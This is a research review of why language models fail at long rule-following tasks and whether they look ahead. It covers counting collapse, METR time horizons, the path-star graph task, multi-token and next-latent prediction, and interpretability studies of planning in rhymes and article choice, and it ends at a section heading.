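*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports data from repetitive tasks where a fixed rule determines each next item. The success rate stayed almost perfect up to a certain length, then fell to zero faster than an exponential. Four formulas with this kind of sharp drop fitted the 19 measured curves about equally well, and far better than a formula that assumes a constant, independent error rate. One of the four includes a factor for how strongly errors build on each other, which equals 1 if they are independent. Its fitted values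 ranged from 1.003 to 1.10, and these small departures from 1 make a large difference over hundreds of steps.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, also found a sudden drop in accuracy, in a task where the model writes very little. The Stanford researchers showed 126 model variants a row of identical symbols, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many there were, with all tools turned off. They started with rows of about 32 symbols and kept lengthening them while the average error stayed under 5 percent of the row's length.

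Each model counted accurately up to some limit, always far below the amount of text it could take in, and then its accuracy collapsed. Past that point, models jumped to round numbers, most often 500, even when the true count was far away. The same thing happened in a harder version, in which the models had to count records whose label matched the innermost item of a nested list. The best model reached 416 matches. Reasoning versions often used several times as many tokens as the ordinary versions of the same models but gained little, and some did worse.

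Dai and Fan also examined the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B, which first miscounted at 27 symbols. Up to that point, a direction in the hidden states tracked the count almost perfectly, but beyond it the pattern disappeared. When they replaced the hidden states at the symbols with those from a row of a different length, the model's answer changed, so the model was using these states to count. Correcting the hidden state along that direction did not reliably fix failed counts.

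This failure happens over many steps of rule-following, but it can't come from errors building up in the output, because the symbols are all in the prompt and the answer is a single number. The model loses the count in its hidden states before it answers. Dai and Fan infer that models don't follow rules in general and only imitate them within a limited range. The evidence for a limit on counting without tools is strong. The evidence for the wider inference is weaker, since the study measured only two kinds of counting, and an agent with access to a computer would count the symbols with one line of code.

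### How long a task can agents finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs to complete it. For each AI agent, it fits a curve relating success rate to human time, using more than a hundred tasks that mostly involve software. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time, since agents usually finish them several times faster than people do.

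*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's first chart, from March 2025,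 showed the horizon doubling about every seven months, and its later estimate for the period since 2023 is a little over four months.

In LeCun's formula, doubling the length a model can manage means halving the error rate, e. A doubling every four months would therefore cut e to an eighth in a year, if the number of steps grows in proportion to the time a human needs for the task. This is possible, but the error rates the formula implies are hard to believe. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens on a task and succeeds half the time would have e = 0.000007, or one error in about 144,000 tokens. Agents probably make many more errors than that, but most are harmless or ones the agent can fix by running its code, reading the error message and trying again.

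If errors occurred at random and at the same rate everywhere, as the formula assumes, all tasks of a given length would have about the same success rate. But in METR's results for tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So chance apparently decided the outcome on only a minority of these tasks.

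Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks with 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily for longer tasks. A constant error rate per step would give a very different pattern, with ten times as many steps reducing a 90 percent success rate to 35 percent. Longer tasks probably differ from short ones in more than their number of steps, for instance by requiring more judgment.

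METR's time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with figures on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those the companies observed. The projections use scores from a different index, so part of the gap may come from converting those scores.

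Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents succeed 80 percent of the time on work that takes a person about 12 minutes. Even that work is far longer than LeCun's formula allows if the error rate is 1 percent per token. At that rate, the chance of success drops below 80 percent after 22 tokens.

### Would another kind of writer escape?

Most of the decay would occur in any system that carries out many dependent steps. The formula (1 − e)ⁿ does not depend on the direction of writing. The chain rule holds for the positions of a text in any order, so the chance that a model gets all 200 positions right is a product of 200 conditional probabilities whether it fills them from the left, from the right or in random order. The chance that a person adds 200 numbers correctly on paper is the same kind of product. Sinha and colleagues note, however, that people usually improve with practice, while their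 models got worse.

Self-conditioning may not be specific to left-to-right models, although it seems more closely tied to them because it comes from text that they can't delete. It happens when a model reads its own mistakes and treats them as a pattern to follow, and the thinking models read the same mistakes without following them. A system that wrote in another order but kept its old results in view could have the same problem. No experiment here settles this, because Sinha and colleagues tested only left-to-right models.

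Writing left to right does restrict how a model can recover from errors. The editing model of Yang and colleagues can erase a wrong token, while a left-to-right model has to add a correction after it, which is fine in a chain of thought but useless in a finished file. A program around the model can lift this restriction by discarding bad text and having the model write a replacement. In the earlier example of 200 steps with a 1 percent error rate, starting over until one attempt is flawless takes about 7.5 attempts on average, or roughly 1,500 steps. If a reliable checker inspects the work after every 20 steps and the model redoes only the blocks that fail, the expected total is about 245 steps. The model still writes left to right with the same error rate, but the expected number of steps now grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially.

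This requires a checker that can recognise a bad block. Compilers, tests and proof checkers can do this for much of programming and mathematics, but many tasks have no comparable checker. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

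## Does training on the next token stop a model from learning to look ahead?

Checking the work block by block helps only if the model writes good blocks often enough for retrying to be worthwhile. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that on some tasks, which they call lookahead tasks, a model trained to predict the next token gets an early token right only by luck, because it never learns how that token depends on later ones. They built a very small lookahead task to test this.

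### A path with one hard step

A model receives a list of one-way links between numbered points, called nodes: 3-7, 6-0, 7-2, 3-6. It also receives a start, 3, and a goal, 0, and has to write the path from start to goal, which is 3, 6, 0.

The first token, 3, is a copy of the start. The next token is harder because 3 links to both 7 and 6, and the model has to find out that 7 leads to 2 and 6 leads to 0 before it chooses between them. After 6, it has no more choices to make, because only one link leaves 6. Working backwards requires no choices, because the only link into 0 comes from 6.

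Bachmann and Nagarajan call this kind of graph a path-star, because separate arms spread out from the start. Each graph has d arms of equal length. They draw the labels at random from 100 numbers and shuffle the links, so a model can't memorise that 6 leads to 0. A model that can follow links but can't look ahead will pick an arm at random and be right with probability 1/d.

### Why the easy tokens don't help with the hard one

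Suppose the correct arm is longer, so that the path is 3, 6, 0, 8, 4 and the goal is 4. Because of teacher forcing, a model learning to predict 0 sees the correct 6 just before it, and can find the link 6-0 and copy the other end. The same lookup produces 8 and 4. This lookup gives the right answer on every training example, so training on more data won't discourage it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

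The lookup does not use the goal. Once the model has learned it, the loss on 0, 8 and 4 is close to zero, so those tokens provide no further signal about which arm to choose. In Wu and colleagues' sin(10x) experiment, later losses did train a model to prepare early, but the later positions needed the prepared result, whereas in the path task the training text already contains what each later position needs.

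That leaves the 6. To find it from the goal, the model must step back from 4 to 8, then to 0, then to 6, and training only gives feedback on whether the final node is right. If any step is wrong, the model ends up at an arbitrary node, so getting two of the three steps right lowers the loss no more than getting none right.

Bachmann and Nagarajan turn this into a bound. If the model must combine l steps, has a set C of candidate operations for each one, and gains nothing until every step is right, learning from the first token alone takes time of order at least

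|C|ˡ

A candidate operation might be "find the current node in the list and take the token k places before it". If k has ten possible values, a three-step path has 1,000 combinations and an 18-step path has 10¹⁸.

The bound has exceptions, and the path task is nearly one. All its steps are the same operation, so a model biased towards repeating one operation would have only ten candidates to try. The model may also have learned the procedure in earlier training, and a three-node path such as 3, 6, 0 needs only one step back. Bachmann and Nagarajan present their mechanism as a conceptual argument with experimental support, not as a formal proof.

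The experiments used 200,000 training examples per graph shape and new graphs of the same shape for testing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model that had already been trained on ordinary text.

| Arms × nodes per arm | Ordinary training | Only the first node after the start | Path written backwards | Answer hidden from the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
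| 2 × 5 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 × 5 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 × 5 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 × 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 × 20 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

Models trained the ordinary way never did better than guessing an arm. A small transformer and Mamba, a network that carries a running state instead of using attention, scored about the same when trained from scratch, so the transformer architecture didn't cause the failure.

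To check that the lookup was responsible for the failure, the researchers also placed a random neighbour right after the start node and let the models continue. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that neighbour's arm to its end at least 95.9 percent of the time, whatever the goal was. A small transformer given the correct first node stayed accurate on paths of up to 40 nodes, which rules out error build-up as the cause.

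Writing the path backwards means each token takes only a single lookup, and accuracy rises to nearly 100 percent. So these networks can learn to carry out the backward procedure when each step has its own feedback.

The last column comes from a method that replaces the answer tokens in the input with a dummy token, in both training and use. The model has to work out every node from the links and the goal. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first and worked towards the start, although the researchers had not prescribed an order. According to Bachmann and Nagarajan, such a model must hold the entire path in its hidden states before it outputs the first node. In this tiny task, holding the entire path means representing the whole task. But the method failed on the larger graphs, and the only model trained from scratch that succeeded was the small transformer, on the smallest graph.

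### Small changes that make the task learnable

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, asked whether a left-to-right model could learn the task under something close to standard training. With no changes to the task's basic form, eight-layer transformers still did no better than guessing after 100 million freshly generated examples, even on graphs of nine nodes. Any one of several modest changes made small graphs learnable:

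- blanking out or replacing some of the earlier answer nodes during training;
- training each position to rank all the remaining nodes of the path, in order, above the other nodes;
- training on graphs whose arms branch again further out, then testing on plain arms;
- letting the goal be any node on an arm, not only the last;
- mixing arms of different lengths.

According to Frydenlund, all of these work because they add easier versions of the hard problem to the training data. In the path 3, 6, 0, 8, 4, blanking out the 6 means the model must find 0 without its neighbour, by working two steps back from the goal instead of three. Moving the goal to 0 leaves only one step, from 0 back to 6. A model that has learned to take one step has much less left to learn when it needs two. The shortcut remains available when goals or lengths vary, so preventing it isn't necessary.

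Frydenlund concludes from some of the failures that the difficulty is in reconstructing an arm, not in planning. In one variant, the model first had to write notes that paired the first node of each arm with its last node. It listed the first nodes correctly but couldn't find the matching last nodes, although this only requires following an arm to its end. Only 4 of 80 runs with such notes learned the task.

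This weakens the broader conclusion Bachmann and Nagarajan drew from the task, but not their explanation of the original failure. Next-token training can teach this kind of lookahead if the training examples range from needing a little of it to needing a lot. But none of Frydenlund's fixes kept working as the number and length of the arms increased.

*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports another fix. Earlier experiments had typically computed the loss only on the path. Trainin and colleagues also computed it on the graph description, so the model had to predict the links, the start and the goal as well. With this extra loss and up to 50 million examples, each used once, left-to-right transformers exceeded 95 percent accuracy in most settings. They failed without the extra loss, and in some settings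 they failed even with it, including one with two arms of ten nodes.

It is still unclear why the extra loss helps. One possible reason is that predicting the goal requires the model to learn which nodes end an arm, meaning those with a link in but no link out.

Trainin and colleagues gave the same task to diffusion models, which can write in any order. The diffusion models needed far fewer examples than the left-to-right models, and the gap widened as the graphs grew. They filled in the nodes nearest the goal first and worked backwards, so each step took a single lookup. The left-to-right models improved in two jumps. They reached 1/d accuracy at about the point where the diffusion models reached full accuracy, and had to learn the lookahead before they got the rest of the path right.

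Two variants of the task explain the gap. When asked for the path in reverse, both kinds of model learned equally fast. When asked only for the node after the start, the diffusion models lost their advantage. Diffusion models therefore seem no better at looking ahead in one step, and gain their advantage by avoiding the need to.

### Predicting several tokens from one position

Multi-token prediction changes the training objective and keeps left-to-right writing. The network gets several output heads, which are final layers that turn a hidden state into token probabilities. At position t, the first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after that, and so on up to k tokens ahead. The loss at that position is

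−(1/k) Σ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ), summed over m = 1 to k

where pₘ is the probability from head m. With k = 1 this is ordinary next-token prediction. In the short path 3, 6, 0, a model trained with k = 2 must predict both 6 and 0 at the start node, without seeing the 6. When it writes an answer, it can discard the extra heads and use the first one to produce one token at a time as before.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared next-token and multi-token training without changing how the models generated text. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, training the model to predict one extra token gave 100 percent accuracy with 500,000 examples, while next-token training stayed at 50 percent for every amount of data they tried.

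The extra head might help only because it defeats the shortcut, so the researchers also built a task without a shortcut. Its graphs were binary trees, where the path branches at every intermediate node, so the previous node no longer determines the next. Next-token training made progress on this task and improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. The advantage was clearest when data or model size was limited. With plenty of both, a model might memorise every possible small tree, which makes those comparisons less informative.

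They then tried two tasks that don't involve graphs. In 3-SAT, the model must write values that make a logical formula true. In Countdown, it must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50 by writing 90 × 8 = 720, then 50 − 20 = 30, then 720 ÷ 30 = 24. The first equation is useful only if its result can be combined with the remaining numbers to reach the target.

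| Tokens predicted at once | 3-SAT accuracy (%) | Countdown accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 10.40 | 60.27 |
| 2 | 28.17 | 60.36 |
| 3 | 69.50 | 63.20 |
| 5 | 82.83 | 62.75 |
| 7 | 87.47 | 64.93 |

The 3-SAT gain is very large, but the formulas have only seven variables, so a computer can check all 128 possible assignments almost instantly. The theorem of Lin and colleagues is about formulas of growing size, so it doesn't apply here. The experiment measures how well a small model learns from 50,000 examples. On Countdown, with a model about sixteen times larger and a million examples, the gain is under five percentage points.

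Multi-token prediction may also help a model combine facts that no single training text contains. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, studied models that must learn one fixed graph from example paths and store it in their weights. They cite earlier work in which ordinary training gave over 90 percent accuracy when the start node or one of its direct neighbours had appeared on a training path to the goal. Accuracy fell to about 60 percent when the closest node that had appeared on such a path was two links from the start.

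Zhong and colleagues analysed a one-layer model trained to predict two tokens ahead. If a training path to some goal passes through node B, the loss on the second token can strengthen the association between that goal and every node that links to B, including nodes that never appeared on a path to that goal. The same process can also make the model learn links that don't exist, though they found this effect to be limited in their experiments.

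### How the gradient comes to favour working backwards

Huang and colleagues also worked out why the extra head matters, using a two-layer transformer and the graph with links 3-7, 6-0, 7-2 and 3-6. The transformer's input has ten positions, with the links in the first eight, the goal in the ninth and the start in the tenth.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
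| Token | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The model must predict 6 at position 10, and two operations are enough. In the first layer, every position copies the token before it. Position 10 then holds the goal, 0, and position 4, where the goal occurs in the list of links, holds 6. In the second layer, position 10 attends to the 0 at position 4 and copies the 6 stored there. It must not attend to the 0 at position 9, which only states the goal.

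The network can represent this solution, but next-token training pushes it away from the first operation, copying the previous token. At the start of training, the second layer spreads its attention evenly, so the prediction is an average of what the first layer has collected at all ten positions. The correct answer is among the links but never at position 9, which always holds the goal. Copying the previous token more strongly therefore lowers the probability of the correct answer.

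Huang and colleagues calculate this effect when all weights are zero. Position 10 contributes −1/100, position 9 contributes +1/648, and the contributions of the other positions average to zero. The sum is negative, so training weakens the copying that the solution requires.

The second head reverses this. Its target is the second token after the start, which is the goal, always at position 9. In the simplified network this head reads the first layer directly, so the gradient from its loss strengthens copying from the previous position without passing through the untrained second layer. The first layer's attention depends only on the distance between positions. Once it has learned to attend one position back from position 10, it also does so from position 4, and the second layer only has to match one 0 with the other. Predicting the goal is trivial because the goal is in the prompt, but it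 is useful because it trains the first layer to copy from the previous position.

The proof depends on a simplified setup in which the goal comes just before the start, each head reads a preassigned layer, and the two layers are trained one after the other. To see whether a similar pattern appears in a normal network, the researchers trained eight-layer transformers on a million graphs with five arms of five nodes. Ordinary next-token training reached 97 percent on the training data and 20 percent on new graphs, the rate for guessing. Training to predict three tokens at once reached 100 percent on both. At the hard token, the three-token model attended mainly to the goal, in its third and fourth layers, while the next-token model attended to the start in its last two.

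Copying the goal can't be the whole explanation for these longer paths. In 3, 6, 0, 8, 4, the three heads at the start predict 6, 0 and 8, but the goal, 4, is one token further on. Frydenlund's explanation, based on easier subproblems, fits better. Token 8 is one step back from the goal, 0 is two and 6 is three, so the extra heads give feedback on intermediate steps that training on the first token alone would not.

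### Predicting the next hidden state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, kept the ordinary next-token loss and also trained the network to predict its own hidden states. During training, a small extra network takes the hidden state at position t and the next token, and predicts the hidden state at position t + 1. One loss measures how far the predicted state is from the real one, and another compares the token probabilities the two states give. Repeating the prediction extends it several positions ahead. The transformer generates text without the extra network.

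Predicting a hidden state provides more information than one correct token does, because the hidden state determines the probabilities of every possible next token. Teoh and colleagues prove that if next-token and hidden-state predictions are both perfect, each hidden state contains everything in the past that matters for predicting the rest of the text. But ordinary training fails to produce accurate next-token predictions on the path task, so the proof can't show that the new objective will fix this, and experiments are needed to test it.

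They kept Bachmann and Nagarajan's difficult conditions, with 200,000 examples and labels drawn from 100 numbers. Next-latent prediction solved nearly every graph of all three shapes, the largest with seven arms of seven nodes. Multi-token prediction did not perform well on all three. It had reached 100 percent accuracy in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but with at least 500,000 examples, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

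Teoh and colleagues also compared the methods on Countdown, using 500,000 training problems. Ordinary training solved 33.1 percent of test problems.

| How far ahead training looks | Multi-token prediction (%) | Next-latent prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2 | 54.8 |
| 4 | 49.7 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 57.3 | 58.7 |

Next-latent prediction leads by a wide margin when training looks one step ahead, but by only 1.4 points when it looks eight steps ahead. Multi-token prediction also improves on ordinary training by far more here than in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Their version had twice as many training problems and kept all numbers and intermediate results below 100, which may have left less room for improvement.

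The models' wrong answers on Countdown look like failures of lookahead. Most of the false arithmetic was in the last equation, where a model that could no longer reach the target wrote a false equation with the target as its result. With training that looked one step ahead, models wrote a valid final equation 54.8 percent of the time under next-latent prediction and at most 42.3 percent of the time under the other methods.

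The study used simple probes to measure how well later tokens could be recovered from hidden states on short children's stories. Multi-token prediction made the hidden states worse for predicting the next token, and probe performance fell sharply at longer distances. Next-latent prediction matched ordinary training at predicting the next token and did best on later tokens, up to twenty ahead. So training a model to predict distant tokens doesn't guarantee that its hidden states will contain more information about distant text.

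### From small graphs to large language models

Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test models larger than GPT-2 Large. They say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text, but they suspect it affects stories. In their example, Bob turns against his friend Alex, and a later chapter reveals that Bob was a double agent. A model in training sees the betrayal before it predicts the explanation, so it can predict the explanation by simple deduction without learning that the writer planned the two together. They conjecture that such a model would invent arbitrary twists and then force a resolution onto them. They haven't tested this and acknowledge that doing so would be hard.

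The shop function has a similar structure, because the braces on line 1 depend on line 40. But the request contains clues about the braces, so a model that understands the request slightly better can predict them slightly better. In the path task, a partly correct procedure doesn't improve the model's predictions.

Training code also contains functions of many lengths, so a model can learn to connect braces with a lookup two lines later before it needs to do so across forty lines. Varying the length was one of the changes that made Frydenlund's graphs learnable. The path task's nodes also have no meaning, which Frydenlund suspects makes the arms harder to reconstruct. This suggests that the failure should be milder in ordinary text, though no experiment here measures how much milder.

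The objectives that fix the failure on the path task brought little or no gain on standard language benchmarks, where large gains might be expected if next-token training left a large gap in language models. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Average benchmark accuracy was 58.82 percent with ordinary training, about 58.7 percent with multi-token prediction and at best 59.21 percent with next-latent prediction. Both added objectives made the models slightly worse at predicting the next token in text like their training data. The benchmarks require little or no extended writing, so they could miss an improvement in planning.

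Huang and colleagues credit multi-token prediction with substantial gains on mathematics and code in earlier work, and they list DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Next, Nemotron 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash among the large models that use it. Its adoption isn't good evidence that those models would otherwise fail to look ahead, because developers also use the extra heads to generate text faster by drafting several tokens at once.

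A large model can sometimes avoid the hard step. If it writes "0, 6, 3" in its chain of thought before answering "3, 6, 0", every token is a single lookup, which a network learned easily in Bachmann and Nagarajan's reversed training. But the model still has to discover that it should work backwards. When Frydenlund let models write the nodes of the correct arm in any order before answering, they did not find the easy backward order themselves. Worked examples can teach a model the method for path-finding, but Bachmann and Nagarajan see no obvious equivalent for writing a novel. They add that similar failures may occur in other tasks that a model never saw in its earlier training.

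## Do models choose later words before they write the earlier ones?

The graph experiments show that a network can learn to finish a path without learning to look ahead for its first step. Large language models learn from far more varied text, and researchers have looked inside them for the kind of lookahead the path task requires, in which the model chooses a later word early and that choice determines the words before it.

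### Reading later words from one hidden state

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested how much of the coming text a single hidden state contains. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New York City". The researchers inserted the hidden state at "in" into an unrelated prompt to see whether the model would write "New York City" there too. The most effective prompt was a ten-token one trained for this task. At some layers it recovered later tokens more than 48 percent of the time, compared with 20.1 percent for guessing from the preceding token alone.

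The method makes later tokens easier to predict by giving the model the correct tokens in between. When the model predicts "York", the text already contains "New", so the inserted state only needs to favor "York" over words like "Jersey" and "Orleans". The researchers also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy was 95 percent where the model was at least 90 percent confident and 26 percent where its confidence was below 30 percent, so the method worked best on text that was easy to predict.

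Wu and colleagues named two possible explanations for why the information is there. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful at later positions, even if it has no use yet. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps most with the next token, which also happens to help with later ones.

To tell these apart, the researchers trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million short passages, once in the ordinary way and once with the restriction from their sin(10x) experiment, which stops the loss at later positions from adjusting computation at earlier ones. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the restricted one 3.40. A third model, which could not look at earlier positions at all, reached 5.33. Access to earlier text therefore lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the restricted model kept about 94 percent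 of that gain. This suggests that breadcrumbs explain nearly all of the benefit of earlier text in a model this small. The gap between ordinary and restricted training grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, although those runs started from weights that ordinary training had already produced.

There is also a third route, because every position shares the same weights. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* measured its effect in a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The network represents some squares even though they don't affect which moves are legal next. Most of the training signal behind those representations seems to have come from the shared weights, and a smaller part from losses at later moves.

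Ma and Rui point out that a position attending strongly to a rhyming word will contain information about that word's sound, whether or not any later computation reads it from there. Decoding a later word therefore doesn't show whether the model uses it, and researchers have to intervene to find out.

### The carrot and the rabbit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for a rhyming couplet with the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

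A couplet is a good test because its last word has to both rhyme and make sense after the words before it. The researchers set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected it to write a plausible line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

Hidden states are hard to read directly because each number in them helps represent many concepts. The team therefore trained a second network to reproduce parts of the model's calculation using features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a sound or the word "rabbit". The researchers could then trace the word "rabbit" in the output back to the features that had made it more likely, and trace those back to earlier features.

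The trace led back to the line break, before the model had written "His". There, features for words that rhyme with "it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

The team then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead: "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The intervention worked only at the line break. Across 25 other poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70 percent of the time.

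The words in between changed too. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to the word "like", whereas the line about habit contains no comparison. In another poem, the first line was "The silver moon casts its gentle light". The model normally followed it with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This meets both conditions that Hanna and Ameisen set for planning, since the early representation determined the last word and the words leading up to it.

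The evidence of planning is strong for these couplets. How often the model plans is less clear, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model sometimes improvises or the method misses some plans. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Claude is also a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on it.

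### A test for planning with sparse features

Nainani and colleagues turned the idea into a general test that researchers can run on open models. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break hidden activity into features much as Anthropic's did. A feature counts as a plan for a later token if it passes two checks. First, that token must be among those whose probability the feature raises most. Second, suppressing the feature early must change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the planned token from the text. If a feature passes the first check but matters only just before the model writes the token, the researchers call this improvisation.

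Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, answered the carrot prompt with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but no feature passed both checks, and there was no sign that the model had planned the rhyme. Some features responded to sounds such as "et" and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab", and together they produced "habit" only at the last word.

On code, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. The team tested 60 basic programming tasks that the model solved correctly and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. The other 36 fell into neither group. The test is inconclusive if the supposed plan already appears in the prompt, or if suppressing the feature produces nonsense. In one of the planning cases, the model had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. Just before the model wrote `digits`, a feature already pointed to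 "sort", which came next in `digits.sort()`. With that feature suppressed, the model began with `max_num =` instead and failed the task.

An earlier version of the model, before it was trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It also planned, but sometimes for the wrong token. In one task it planned for both the "2" in the right formula and a minus sign from a wrong formula, and suppressing the plan for the minus sign produced the right answer.

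That task also shows how the test can mislead. The model had to compute the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and the researchers traced its plan for the "2" back to the word "find" near the start of the prompt. But the prompt opens with a request for a function to find something, so at "find" the model had almost certainly not yet read what it was supposed to find, and a feature there can't encode a plan for this formula. Suppressing that feature still made the model write a different, wrong function, so an intervention can pass both checks by disturbing the model in some more general way.

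### "A" or "an"

Choosing between "a" and "an" is a simpler test, because the choice depends on the next word. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, sentences such as one describing a person who handles financial records (an accountant). All five did well when the correct article was "a", which is far more common. The two smallest never chose "an". Results improved with size, but only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" more than 80 percent of the time when it was correct.

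These failures can happen even when a model can work out the answer. In a similar task, where the model had to continue a sentence about how many dogs were left, models below 14 billion parameters could work out the number but chose the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog".

The researchers then looked for features that represented the upcoming word, such as "accountant", at the point where the model chose "a" or "an". Setting these features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had wrongly chosen "a". Cases that called for "a" hardly changed. Multiplying the features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they seem to have a weak version of the same mechanism.

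Most of the planning features' effect on "a" and "an" passes through intermediate features that promote those words. When the researchers boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the effect became much weaker. This counts against the explanation that the "accountant" feature resembles "an" in the model's internal vectors and raises its probability directly, without anything like working backwards. The dog sentences count against the explanation that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, because "is 1" is hardly a unit.

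This kind of planning doesn't need pre-caching. Working out "accountant" early helps the model choose the article it is about to write, so the ordinary next-token loss rewards it. Even the restricted training of Wu and colleagues could in principle teach this. A vague idea of the coming word also helps a little, whereas a partly correct search in the path task doesn't help at all. The small gap they measured is therefore weak evidence about this ability.

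There are still reasons for planning to develop late. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that working backwards from a planned word is hard to learn because each kind of case needs its own mechanism, and that models first exhaust simpler ways of reducing their loss. Teacher forcing may also reduce the pressure to plan, since the training text supplies the right "an" even when the model would have got it wrong.

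In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found the effect in much smaller models. They asked questions whose answers were nouns such as "elephant" or "whale" and collected hidden states near the end of each question. They took the average difference between the states for two nouns as a steering vector and added it at one position to push the model from one noun towards the other. Steering from "elephant" to "whale" made the models use "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun appeared. This held for all 23 models they tested, from 1 billion parameters up. Their questions were easy, though, because they kept only those that at least two of three small models answered correctly, and each prompt began with worked examples of both articles. They also measured a shift in how often models used each article, which is an easier standard than getting "an" right.

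Maar and colleagues also tested whether the later word controls the earlier one or the other way round. They gave Gemma-3-27B a problem in which 4 of 7 keys were lost and asked how many were left. The model normally writes "are 3". When they steered it towards answers of 1 at the question mark, it wrote "is" in 93 percent of cases and went on to "1" in 58 percent. The steering vector must have carried something about the number itself, not only about the verb, because the model never answered 1 when the researchers typed "is" into the prompt without steering. These figures come from a single prompt, and in the wider test steering seldom changed the number.

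In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) examined how three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters use the coming word to choose between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the word's sound, not its spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university". They trained a classifier on the models' token vectors for words where spelling and sound agree, and it correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions. Almost all of the information about sound lay along a single direction in the vectors.

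They then created tokens that the models had never seen and that differed only along this direction, and put them into a sentence for the models to translate. At the consonant end the models preferred "a", and as the researchers moved the token towards the vowel end, the preference switched to "an". Memorised pairs of article and noun can't explain this. The researchers also found that when a model is about to write the article, it predicts the word that will follow and uses its sound to choose between "a" and "an". However, the invented tokens were already in the sentence to be translated, which made this test easier than working out "accountant" from a description.

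### Steering a rhyme in open models

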